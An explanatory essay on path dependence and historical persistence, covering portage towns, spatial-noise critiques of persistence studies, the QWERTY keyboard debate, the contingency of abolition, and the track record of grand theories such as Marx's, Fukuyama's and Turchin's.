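*Portage and Path Dependence* (Bleakley and Lin, 2012) studies the opposite case, where towns remained after their original advantage disappeared. In early America, boats carried most long-distance goods, and crews had to unload them at rapids or falls and haul them overland, which is called portage. Traders met at these places, and towns grew up around them. Richmond, for example, stands at the falls of the James River, on the "fall line" where rivers drop to the south-eastern coastal plain. Canals and railways later made portage unnecessary. The average fall-line county's share of water-transport jobs along its river fell from 13% in 1880 to less than 3% by 1930.

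The portage towns didn't shrink, and in 2000, counties near an old portage site had about two and a half times the population density of otherwise similar counties in the same river basins. Rivers that drain a larger area above the falls once brought more trade, and a 10% larger drainage area goes with about 4% higher density at the falls today. Augusta, Georgia, which has a large drainage area upstream, is about ten times the size of Louisville, Georgia, which stands at the falls of a smaller river nearby. The Mississippi carries so much water that it has no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and no city stands there.

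Bleakley and Lin also ran a *placebo test*, which applies the same method where there should be no effect. They treated spots further inland on the same rivers as if they had been portage sites. The estimated effects were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A town can outlive its purpose without being path-dependent, however, because it may be shrinking very slowly. Suppose a town is twice as large as its present advantages can support, and the excess (on a logarithmic scale) halves every century. It would still be 41% too large after 100 years and 19% too large after 200. Someone who observed it only once could not tell it from a town that had settled permanently at that size.

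Economists distinguish slow adjustment from permanent effects of early events by asking what happens as a place becomes more crowded. If crowding always makes the next arrival worse off, each site has one long-run size, and only durable assets such as houses can delay the return to it. If people gain enough from being near one another, a site can have several possible long-run sizes, and early events determine which one it reaches. Researchers can test for slow adjustment by measuring whether the differences caused by early events shrink over time.

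Relative to the rest of their river basins, the portage sites' population density was over 50% higher in the late twentieth century than before 1870. The sites also outgrew places that had been equally dense in the late nineteenth century, and only later grew at the same rate. Old houses don't explain this, because a smaller share of the housing at portage sites dates from the portage era than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin can't rule out some other large, durable asset that they didn't measure, but the widening gap doesn't fit slow decline well.

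The pattern looks like hysteresis. In later work quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Bleakley and Lin argue that a common model in which geography alone determines city sizes can't explain such cases.

### Roman towns in Britain and France

A larger shock did move towns in Britain. The collapse of the Western Roman Empire ended urban life there for a time, while many towns in France survived. *Resetting the urban network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2018) found that medieval towns in Britain were less often on old Roman sites than those in France and had better access to navigable water. The difference mattered because towns without access to the coast grew more slowly in both countries between 1200 and 1800. Michaels and Rauch conclude that many French towns were stuck in poor locations.

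According to a discussion of the paper quoted in the blog post *stickiness of cities* (2017), 16 of France's 20 largest cities stand on or near a Roman town, but only 2 of Britain's 20 do. In 1700, 87% of Britain's urban population lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56% of France's.

This comparison covers many towns but only two countries. Britain is also an island, so its towns would probably have been nearer the sea anyway. The slower growth of inland towns in both countries is better evidence that the old sites held towns back.

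The three studies conflict less than they seem to. In Japan and at the American portages, people could still expect others to be in the same place, and the cities lasted. In Britain, urban life stopped for so long that they no longer could, and new towns appeared elsewhere. If that is the right explanation, destroying a leader's assets may do little to end its dominance as long as everyone expects it to return. An early lead could also outlast the reason for it by a century or more. These findings don't show how often a lead becomes entrenched in the first place, because portage sites that never became towns left little trace in the records, and Bleakley and Lin include them only by counting every place where a major river crosses the fall line.

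### A colonial boundary in Peru

Other researchers claim that institutions, as well as towns, have effects that last for centuries. They have linked the death rates of early European settlers to the quality of modern governments, the slave trade to poverty in Africa today, and medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazis. Most of these studies compare regions or countries that differ in many other ways.

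The economist Melissa Dell's 2010 study of Peru has one of the strongest designs. Under a system called the *mita*, the Spanish colonial government forced communities in one area to send men to work in its mines. Dell compared households on either side of the old boundary and found that those on the mita side are poorer today. If officials drew the line without regard to soil, altitude or anything else that affects income, people just inside and just outside it should differ mainly in their history.

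Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether the difference is permanent or slowly fading. To separate persistence from path dependence, researchers would need to measure the gap at several dates, as Bleakley and Lin did with population. More basically, the gaps reported in this literature may not be real.

### Why a thousand towns may count as a hundred

Researchers usually judge such results by the t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect and the observations are independent, a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction occurs about 5% of the time. In *Understanding persistence slides* (2020), the economist Morgan Kelly found t-statistics above 3.3 in 14 of 25 published studies. A value that large should occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. Six of the studies had values above 5.1, which should occur about once in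 ten million. Trying many analyses and reporting only the best one, as critics often suspect researchers of doing, could hardly produce numbers this large.

Kelly's explanation is that neighbouring places resemble each other. A map on which height represents income usually has gentle hills and valleys, because rich towns tend to be near other rich towns. A map of medieval heresy trials would also have hills and valleys, in different places. If you lay one map over the other, some hills on the first will line up with hills or valleys on the second by chance. Each coincidence covers dozens of towns, and a standard analysis counts every town as separate evidence.

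Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, measured how often unrelated maps appear related. He generated pairs of random maps in which nearby points had similar values, sampled both at the same 200 random points, and tested whether one map predicted the other. When the similarity faded out over a tenth of the map's width, about 20% of the t-statistics were above 2. When it faded out over three tenths, nearly half were above 2 and a quarter were above 3. In the second case, a t-statistic had to reach 5.5 to be as unlikely by chance as 2 is supposed to be.

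Real towns cluster together, which makes the problem worse. *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (Kelly 2021) gives an example using the locations of historical African tribes. A fifth of the random maps produced t-statistics beyond 3.8, and the standard errors were only a third of their proper size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the sample was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many observations, all independent.

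Comparing places across a boundary doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring places tend to be alike, so the two sides can differ by chance. Kelly simulated random incomes at the locations in Dell's study, and half of the simulations showed a difference across the mita boundary with a t-statistic above 7.5. That figure exaggerates the problem for Dell, because the simulated incomes varied smoothly from place to place. In later estimates, similarity between neighbours accounts for only about 7% of the variation in Dell's data once a broad regional trend is removed.

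### Published studies against random maps

Kelly tested 27 published studies against random noise. He replaced the historical variable with a random map to see how often the map predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did. He also replaced the modern outcome with noise to see how often the real history appeared to predict it. Only about a quarter of the results held up. In roughly half of the simulations, a random map predicted the Nazi vote better than medieval pogroms did.

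The result on settler deaths easily passed this test, but Kelly's random maps had no large-scale trends, such as the rise in income from the tropics towards the poles. Two variables that both follow such a trend will be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* checked 25 studies for trends, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

Statisticians have several ways to correct for similarity between neighbours, and these can give very different results. For one study, Kelly obtained t-statistics from 0.9 to 2.5 depending on the correction and its settings. Conley and Kelly therefore used simulations to check the corrections themselves in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; *Journal of International Economics* version 2025). They applied two tests to one main regression from each of 30 studies.

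The placebo test estimated how smoothly each historical variable varied across the map, then generated many fake histories with the same smoothness. Shuffling the real values wouldn't have worked, because giving Sweden's history to Argentina would destroy the similarity between neighbours that causes false positives. If a study's method is sound, about 5% of the fake histories should look significant. The test was possible for 24 studies. In 21 of them, more than 10% of the fake histories looked significant, and in one study 58% did.

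The synthetic-outcome test keeps the real history and replaces the modern outcome with a trend plus noise. If the real history predicts these invented outcomes about as well as it predicts the true ones, there is no good evidence that it affected anything.

Conley and Kelly also proposed a better method. It first fits a smooth surface to the map to remove geographic trends. It then estimates the uncertainty from a few large blocks of territory, usually four, which are far more independent of one another than neighbouring towns.

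| Version of the 30 regressions | Significant at the 5% level | Distinguishable from synthetic outcomes at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 29 | 16 |
| With a simple regional trend added | 20 | 13 |
| With the smooth surface and large blocks | 2 | 1 |

If none of the 30 effects existed, one or two would be expected to pass by luck, so noise alone would produce the last row. But the new method also has little power to detect real effects, because with four blocks a t-statistic must exceed about 3.2 to be significant. If a real effect had only a 20% chance of passing, the probability of failure would be 0.80 for a real effect and 0.95 for a nonexistent one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.84. One failure would then lower a reader's belief in that effect from 50% to 46%. The 30 results together are stronger evidence against the effects, since about six would be expected to pass if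 all were real. Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" how important these legacies are.

There are other reasons not to dismiss the whole literature. Removing a trend can remove a genuine effect, for instance if the historical cause was stronger in the north than in the south. Most of the original papers contain several analyses and much historical evidence, and Conley and Kelly stress that a failure in one regression doesn't discredit the others. Results also depend on the test used. The pogrom result, which had done badly against Kelly's first random maps, stayed significant when Conley and Kelly analysed a version with more controls and added a regional trend, though the settler result did not.

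One of the two results that pass is from a study of the Spanish Inquisition's effect on modern incomes, co-written by Hans-Joachim Voth, who also co-wrote the pogrom study. Under a second method, which estimates the effect separately in each block, the Inquisition result disappears, while a previously failing result on the tsetse fly and African population density passes. With so few results passing, it is hard to know whether those that do are true or passed by chance. In 18 of 27 studies, the estimated effect pointed the opposite way in at least one block, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a cause works the same way everywhere.

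In the published regression for Dell's study, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.001. It rose to 0.32 with a simple spatial trend, and was between 0.06 and 0.19 with the new method, depending on the number of blocks. The true effect could still be substantial, because the mita districts lie together and a smooth trend can partly imitate the step at the boundary that Dell was trying to measure. But if one of the best designs in the field leaves this much doubt, a high t-statistic is not enough to support claims about effects over centuries.

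### Comparison groups for AI

Researchers who study the early effects of AI will face the same problem, but the cases that resemble each other won't always be geographically close. Conley and Kelly note that their method can use economic distance instead of geographical distance. For example, companies that rely on the same AI model may change in similar ways when its developer updates it. If 300 companies were split evenly among three models, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between any two that share a model, they would provide only about as much information for estimating an average as 28 independent companies.

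Placebo tests would also help in checking claims about AI. A researcher who finds that regions which adopted AI early now have more concentrated industries could generate fake adoption patterns that cluster like the real one, then count how often these also "predict" concentration. The researcher could also check whether the supposed effect appears in data from before the AI tools existed. Either test could expose a false claim within weeks, without requiring a theory of lock-in.

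The portage study suggests asking whether companies that lead in AI stay ahead once their original advantage has gone. For example, a firm might owe its position to early access to scarce chips. If chips became plentiful and its lead over similar firms kept growing for years, a slow return to normal would be a poor explanation for that lead. If the lead shrank, the early access probably mattered only while chips were scarce. Researchers would have to include firms that had the same access and failed, as Bleakley and Lin included falls where no town grew.

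Natural experiments compare places, so they can't test a claim about one outcome for the whole world, which has no second world to compare it with. They can also miss a change that affects all the places equally. Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the population, so if the war had halved the population of every city in Japan, their method would have found no effect. Likewise, if AI weakened voters' influence by the same amount in early-adopting and late-adopting countries, a comparison between the two groups would show no difference, however large the loss.

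## Case histories: the QWERTY keyboard and the abolition of slavery

Some events that people cite as proof that history could have gone differently happened only once, with no unaffected case to compare them with. Historians instead have to examine who knew what, which alternatives people tried, and the order in which things happened. Economists have argued since 1985 about whether QWERTY became the standard keyboard through an accident of timing, and historians have argued for much longer about whether slavery was bound to end.

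### How QWERTY won

The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. The metal arms of his typewriter jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and some rival designs had no arms to jam. Two of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

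David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and, he says, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was more useful to an office that could hire people trained on its layout, and a layout was more worth learning if many offices used it. Typists found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

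David compares this to a Pólya urn with stronger feedback than the plain version, so that one colour eventually takes over completely. For example, let x be QWERTY's share of typists so far, and suppose the next typist chooses it with probability

x²/(x² + (1 − x)²).

When QWERTY's share is 60%, the probability that the next user chooses it is 69%, so its lead tends to grow. At a 40% share the probability is 31%, and QWERTY tends to lose ground. People may also choose a layout just because they expect others to, which can magnify an early lead.

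David warned that one story can't establish how much of the world works this way. But he also wrote that competition had driven the industry into standardising on "the wrong system", a stronger claim that needed evidence of a better system. As evidence, he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s that supposedly showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

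### Was Dvorak's keyboard better?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. They retold the case for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), which describes how they searched several major libraries for the Navy's report on Dvorak before finding a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse.

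In the Navy report, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 practised on QWERTY and gained only 28%. But the report calculated the two gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid much of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later ran a rival trial, had conducted the Navy experiment himself.

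In his own trial, for a US government agency in the 1950s, Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak. They needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Ten QWERTY typists of similar skill then trained alongside them and improved faster. Two smaller studies in the 1970s found that after about 100 hours of retraining, typists were roughly as fast on Dvorak as they had been on QWERTY.

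These results are good reason to disbelieve the ten-day figure, but they come from people who already knew QWERTY. They don't show which layout a beginner should learn, or which would have been the better standard to adopt in 1890. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite are more useful for those questions. Those based on hand and finger movements put the two layouts within a few percentage points of each other.

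The Navy figure is also hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would recover the cost at least 23 times in a year, and it is hard to believe that every large employer ignored such a return. David had suggested that firms didn't want to pay for skills that typists could take to another job. That would explain why a firm refused an investment that took three years to pay off, but not one that took ten days, because few typists quit that soon.

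### Worse, or only different

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice constrains later ones but does no harm. In the second, the choice leaves people with something worse than an alternative, though nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, the choice is a mistake that people could have avoided, or could still correct for a net gain. David's claim about "the wrong system" is of the third degree, and they accuse him of making it sound plausible with evidence for the weaker degrees.

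They also argue that third-degree cases should be rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can profit from it. They take an example from the economist Brian Arthur in which technology A pays its first user 10 and technology B pays its first user 4, but B pays more once enough people have adopted it. Users who look only at their immediate payoff all choose A. But if the technologies have owners who expect 100 users, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them, compared with 1,450 for the owner of A, so B should win.

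The calculation assumes that both technologies start at the same time. Dvorak's layout arrived about forty years after QWERTY became standard, so its backers would have had to compensate typists for giving up skills they already had. Still, an early lead can disappear quickly. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975, and the rival VHS format didn't reach American shops until 1977. VHS was outselling Betamax there within months, largely because its tapes ran longer.

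David's weaker claim does not depend on whether Dvorak's keyboard is better than QWERTY. If several layouts were equally good, early accidents could still have decided which one people use today. Dvorak's keyboard did not exist in the 1890s, so the test is whether another layout of the time would have become standard if touch typing had spread first on machines that used it.

The surviving evidence is consistent with QWERTY winning through early luck and with it winning because no rival was much better. In one popular version, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in 1888. As Liebowitz and Margolis report in Reason, newspapers of the time described many such contests. Within months, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and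 a colleague typed 129 blindfolded on the same make. These reports refute the McGurrin story and weaken David's claim that touch typing was exclusive to Remington. Liebowitz and Margolis infer that the other layouts had a fair chance and lost because they offered no real advantage. But David's account also requires good rivals, since early luck would have mattered little if QWERTY had been far superior.

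QWERTY's spread abroad is just as ambiguous. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and relatives such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ were highly efficient solutions to local needs. But these layouts differ from QWERTY by only a few keys, which we would also expect if manufacturers had started with an inherited design and adjusted it. Archives can't settle the matter because they can't show what would have happened in the 1890s if typing schools had bought Caligraphs.

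David later answered his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*. He argued that path dependence has subtler implications for policy than they thought and suggested that economists' resistance to the idea was itself a case of lock-in.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Historians and social scientists can still test parts of such a story by *process tracing*, which means working out what traces a proposed cause should have left along the way and then looking for them. A "hoop" test looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true, so failing to find it seriously weakens the claim. A "smoking gun" test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false, though it may well be missing even if the claim is true. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, compares such evidence to finding a murder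 suspect holding a recently fired gun.

Likelihood ratios quantify the difference between hoop evidence and smoking-gun evidence. Suppose the hoop evidence has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, while the smoking-gun evidence has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02.

| Test | Effect on the odds if found | Effect if not found | Belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | × 1.9 | ÷ 10 | 66% if found, 9% if not |
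| Smoking gun | × 15 | × 0.71 | 94% if found, 42% if not |

Failing the hoop test divides the claim's odds by ten because the probability that the evidence would be missing was 0.05 if the claim was true and 0.5 if it was false. Other evidence falls between the two types, which *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* treats as zones on a continuous scale.

One hoop test for QWERTY is the order of events. If typists' skills forced manufacturers to adopt the layout, rival makers should have switched to it after touch typists had learned it, and they did. But they would have done the same if customers simply liked QWERTY, so passing this test is only weak evidence. A smoking gun would be a letter from about 1895 in which a manufacturer complained that its own layout was faster but its customers couldn't find anyone to use it. David's paper quotes no such letter, but this counts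 only slightly against his explanation, because most business letters from the time have probably not survived.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. Dozens of authors repeated David's story, and Liebowitz and Margolis suspected that many who cited the Navy study had never read it. All the citations of that study together count as only one piece of evidence.

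### Was abolition an accident?

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen. If moral change depends that much on circumstance, the values that powerful AI systems might one day preserve could also depend on who was in charge when the systems were built.

Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years, and it was still profitable when Britain turned against it. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and an 1833 act ended slavery in most of the empire. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade had cost it nearly 2% of national income a year. MacAskill concludes that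 economic interest can't explain abolition. He gives much of the credit to activists, especially the Quakers, and thinks that without their campaign slavery might well be legal and widespread today.

He relies on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) explains why an organised movement appeared in the 1780s, when many Britons had disapproved of slavery for decades and done nothing. Brown attributes this largely to the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery during the war, and after losing the colonies many Britons wanted to restore their country's moral standing. Opposing the slave trade became a way to gain prestige. Without the war, the disapproval might have stayed private.

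The dates fit Brown's account. The war ended in 1783, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in 1787, and Parliament received more than 500 petitions against the trade in 1792. But this is another hoop test, and the first large factories and a religious revival date from the same decade.

### Economic and moral rivals

Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) gives the classic economic explanation of abolition. According to Williams, Britain's sugar colonies declined after American independence, and the new industrialists no longer needed them. If he is right, the decline should have begun before Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, so trade records provide a hoop test. Seymour Drescher examined those records in *Econocide* (1977) and found that the slave colonies were still growing and still central to British trade. With the probabilities in the table,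 a reader who gave Williams's explanation a 50% chance should now give it about 9%. That applies only to the 1807 ban, since by 1833 the British colonies were losing ground to Cuba and Brazil.

In 1985 the historian Thomas Haskell offered a different economic explanation, one that did not depend on falling profits. He argued that markets taught people to keep long-term promises and to think about the distant effects of their actions, which made them feel responsible for the suffering of strangers. If he is right, commercial societies might have turned against slavery eventually, however profitable it was. But the Netherlands had been intensely commercial for two centuries, and no mass movement against slavery arose there. Slavery continued in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Markets were therefore not enough to bring about abolition, though they may have made it possible.

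Others see abolition as part of a general moral change, and can point to the many places that acted at around the same time. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and France abolished colonial slavery in 1794. These decisions would be strong evidence that abolition was coming anyway if they had been independent, but Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic worked together, and Danish ministers expected Britain to act soon.

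France abolished slavery after a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, but restored it elsewhere in 1802. The revolt is a difficulty for an account centred on British activists, because the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves. No other slave revolt succeeded on that scale. Korea freed about 66,000 government slaves in 1801. Because Korea had very little contact with Europe, this is better evidence of a wider tendency towards abolition than another Atlantic case would be, but the change was partial, and slavery remained legal there until 1894.

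Some of the evidence that luck influenced abolition shows only that it affected the timing. In 1796 a bill to end the British slave trade failed in the House of Commons by 74 votes to 70, reportedly while several of its supporters were at the opera. Their absence may have delayed the end of the trade by eleven years, but it doesn't show that slavery could have lasted to the present.

MacAskill's claim depends on how likely a later abolition movement was to succeed if the British campaign had never happened. Suppose each later decade had a 10% chance of producing a successful movement somewhere. The chance of none in the 22 decades since 1807 would be about 10%. If each decade's chance were only 2%, the chance of none would be 64%. We can't tell from the documents of the 1780s which rate is more accurate, because they concern the movement that did form. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union subjected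 millions of people to forced labour, which shows that industrial states can still turn to coercion on a huge scale and makes it harder to assume the 10% rate. Even a delay in abolition could be serious if machines one day preserve whatever values people hold when the machines arrive.

### Whether one history is enough

Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, argue that historical case studies are the wrong tool for showing path dependence. They say researchers often confuse a self-reinforcing historical process with its outcome, a state that persists. They recommend more controlled methods, such as simulations, experiments and systematic study of counterfactuals. A historian who works backwards from a lasting outcome can nearly always find some early accident, but can't rerun history without it to see whether the outcome would change.

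The sociologist James Mahoney also sets a demanding standard but thinks historians can meet it. In a passage quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he says they must trace an outcome back to particular events and then show that earlier conditions can't explain those events. His definition includes "reactive sequences", in which each event provokes the next without reinforcing the one before. Brown's account of abolition begins with such a sequence, in which a war provoked self-criticism, which then encouraged a campaign. A definition that requires self-reinforcement would exclude this sequence, however much the outcome depended on it.

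García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, explain how a single case could support such a claim. They call an event contingent if it was unexpected given clearly stated expectations, and they measure this by the share of possible worlds in which it doesn't happen. To judge whether the event was necessary for the outcome, a historian looks for the smallest change to the past that would remove the event but leave the outcome in place. For example, within months of the London committee's founding, people in Manchester sent Parliament a petition against the slave trade with more than 10,000 signatures. If they would soon have organised a national campaign themselves, the committee was less necessary than it looks.

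García-Montoya and Mahoney also point out that an important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. This is a problem for anyone who uses Brown's work to argue that abolition was an accident. Suppose the American colonies were likely to break away at some point, and a humiliated Britain was then likely to look for a moral cause. Abolition would still have depended on the Revolution, but it would have been a likely result of conditions that existed long before. They also suggest testing a rival explanation, in which many small, unremarkable causes push gradually in the same direction. For abolition, these might include rising literacy, cheaper newspapers and growing churches.

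Comparing possible worlds is a useful discipline, but it doesn't replace a second run of history, because those worlds exist only in the historian's judgement. Two scholars who agree about every document could still put the chance of abolition at 30% and 80%. Vergne and Durand prefer simulations and experiments, which can be repeated but give less evidence about what actually happened. A simulation can show that a product with a small lead may take over a market, and an experiment can measure how fast beginners learn two keyboard layouts, but neither can establish how strongly typists in 1890 followed the majority.

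Researchers could estimate that number from 1890s newspaper job advertisements and typing-school enrolments, which might show whether more students chose the Caligraph in cities where more offices owned one, and by how much. They could then put the estimate into David's model and see how often QWERTY loses.

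## The record of grand theories of social change

Grand theories of social change are meant to show where whole societies are heading and why, while historians of the typewriter or of abolition try to explain how one thing happened. Many accounts of AI's long-run future are grand theories. It is too early to judge most of them by results, but older theories have had decades to succeed or fail.

### Marx, and Popper's objection

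Karl Marx argued that capitalism would bring about its own end. In *Capital* (1867), he predicted that competition would concentrate ownership in fewer and fewer hands, while workers grew more miserable, better organised and more rebellious until they took over. He also thought the rate of profit would tend to fall as firms spent more on machines. If c is spending on machines and materials, v is spending on wages, and s is the surplus left for the owner, the rate of profit is

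s/(c + v).

Marx defined the rate of profit as s/(c + v), where c is spending on machinery and materials, v is wages and s is surplus value. If all three equal 1 for a firm, its rate of profit is 50%. If c rises to 4, the rate falls to 20%. But better machines also let each worker produce more, and if s rises to 2.5, the rate returns to 50%. Marx listed several such counteracting influences without saying how strong they would be, so a falling rate of profit would support his theory, but a steady one wouldn't refute it.

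Marx's predictions about workers were easier to check. In Britain, the leading industrial country of his day, real wages rose substantially in the second half of the nineteenth century. Communists first took power in 1917 in Russia, where most people were peasants, rather than in Britain or Germany. Marx's defenders replied that he meant workers would become poorer relative to owners. Lenin argued that profits from empire had bought off the better-paid workers in rich countries, but he offered this explanation only after the prediction had failed. A better reply is that in 1882, 35 years before the Russian Revolution, Marx and Engels wrote that a revolution in Russia might set off others in the West. However, the communist uprisings in Germany and Hungary after the First World War soon collapsed.

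The prediction may also have affected whether it came true. Jedlička points out that Marx's followers and opponents both acted on his analysis, which changed the society it described. In the 1880s, for example, Bismarck introduced insurance for German workers partly to draw them away from socialism. If fear of revolution leads to reforms that prevent one, a theory that correctly described the pressures toward revolution can still be wrong about the result.

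In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. It depends heavily on what people come to know, and anyone who could work out next century's knowledge today would already have it. Popper also accused Marx and others of confusing trends with laws. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions do, but a trend lasts only as long as the particular circumstances behind it. He added that human history is a single process, so there is no second case on which to test a law of its development.

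Popper's argument about knowledge is weaker against forecasts that depend little on new discoveries. Demographers can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because those people are already alive. Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. But his argument applies fully to accounts of AI's future, which depend on what researchers, and eventually machines, will discover.

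### Does wealth bring democracy?

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy. Many modernization theorists went further and expected countries to become democratic as they grew rich. Rich countries are more democratic on average, but something else could have made them both rich and democratic.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own constant. The constant absorbs the influence of anything that doesn't change over the period, such as geography or colonial history. For example, the paper compares the United States with Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but the two countries' histories could explain both differences. Fixed effects remove this comparison between countries and test whether Colombia tended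 to become more democratic when it became richer by its own standards.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that the link between income and democracy disappeared once they controlled for fixed differences between countries. They also found no effect when they used only changes in income that came from outside sources. To explain why richer countries still tend to be more democratic, they look back 500 years. The countries that grew richest over that period also became the most democratic, which fits the idea that societies set off on different paths at critical moments. This explanation replaces a theory in which every country has the same destination with one in which early events matter a great deal.

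The evidence for those early events is open to doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues reported in 2005 that, among former European colonies, the link disappeared even without fixed effects once they accounted for historical causes of development. But three of the four authors also wrote the study of settler deaths whose result lost statistical significance in Conley and Kelly's reanalysis.

*Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the fixed-effects method was bound to produce insignificant results, and that a small change reveals a strong effect of income. Fixed effects do discard a lot of information. Suppose nine tenths of the variation in income is between countries and one tenth is within countries over time. Using only the variation within countries would, other things being equal, make the standard error about 3.2 times larger, so a t-statistic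 of 5 would fall to about 1.6 even if the true effect were the same.

Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that income does have significant effects on democracy, but that they differ between former colonies and other countries. In their published 2014 version, the effect was positive in countries that had never been colonies and negative in former colonies. The original theory made no exception for former colonies.

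The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had argued more narrowly in 1997 that wealth protects existing democracies but doesn't create them. Their evidence was that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Their claim is closer to what Lipset originally wrote, and a single collapse in a rich country would count against it.

### The end of history

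Francis Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, suggested in a 1989 essay that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He argued that no rival system of ideas would again have comparable appeal, so over the long run countries would move towards liberal democracy and stay there, though he expected wars and coups to continue.

One test of Fukuyama's thesis is the number of free countries. It rose sharply in the years after he wrote, as communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. But Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, then reported a decline in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024. China grew rich without becoming a democracy. Fukuyama's defenders reply that his thesis concerned ideas, and that few people outside China want to copy its system. Fukuyama himself argued in *The Atlantic* in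 2022 that recent failures in Russia and China had shown the weaknesses of rule by one man.

This defence counts a new democracy as evidence for the theory but dismisses a lost one as a temporary setback. Fukuyama claims, in effect, that liberal democracy is the only attractor, so a different stable state would refute him. But he never said how long a rival would have to last, so even an autocracy that survives for 50 years can be explained away as a slow transition to democracy.

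### A forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before turning to history, made a much more specific prediction. In 2010 he wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to be one of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He relied on structural-demographic theory, which holds that pressure for revolt builds up slowly and somewhat predictably, even though nobody can foresee the event that sets it off. His measure of the pressure is

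Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

MMP is the potential for mass mobilisation, which rises when wages lag behind national income, more people live in cities, and people in their twenties make up a larger share of the population. EMP is competition among the elite, who come to outnumber the positions they want. SFD combines the national debt with distrust of the government. The formula multiplies the three, so raising each by a quarter nearly doubles Ψ.

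Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the prediction against counts of protests and riots up to 2018. Both had increased about tenfold in the United States and risen sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The prediction was a real success, because violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before 2010, depending on the country, and anyone who had simply extended that trend would have been wrong.

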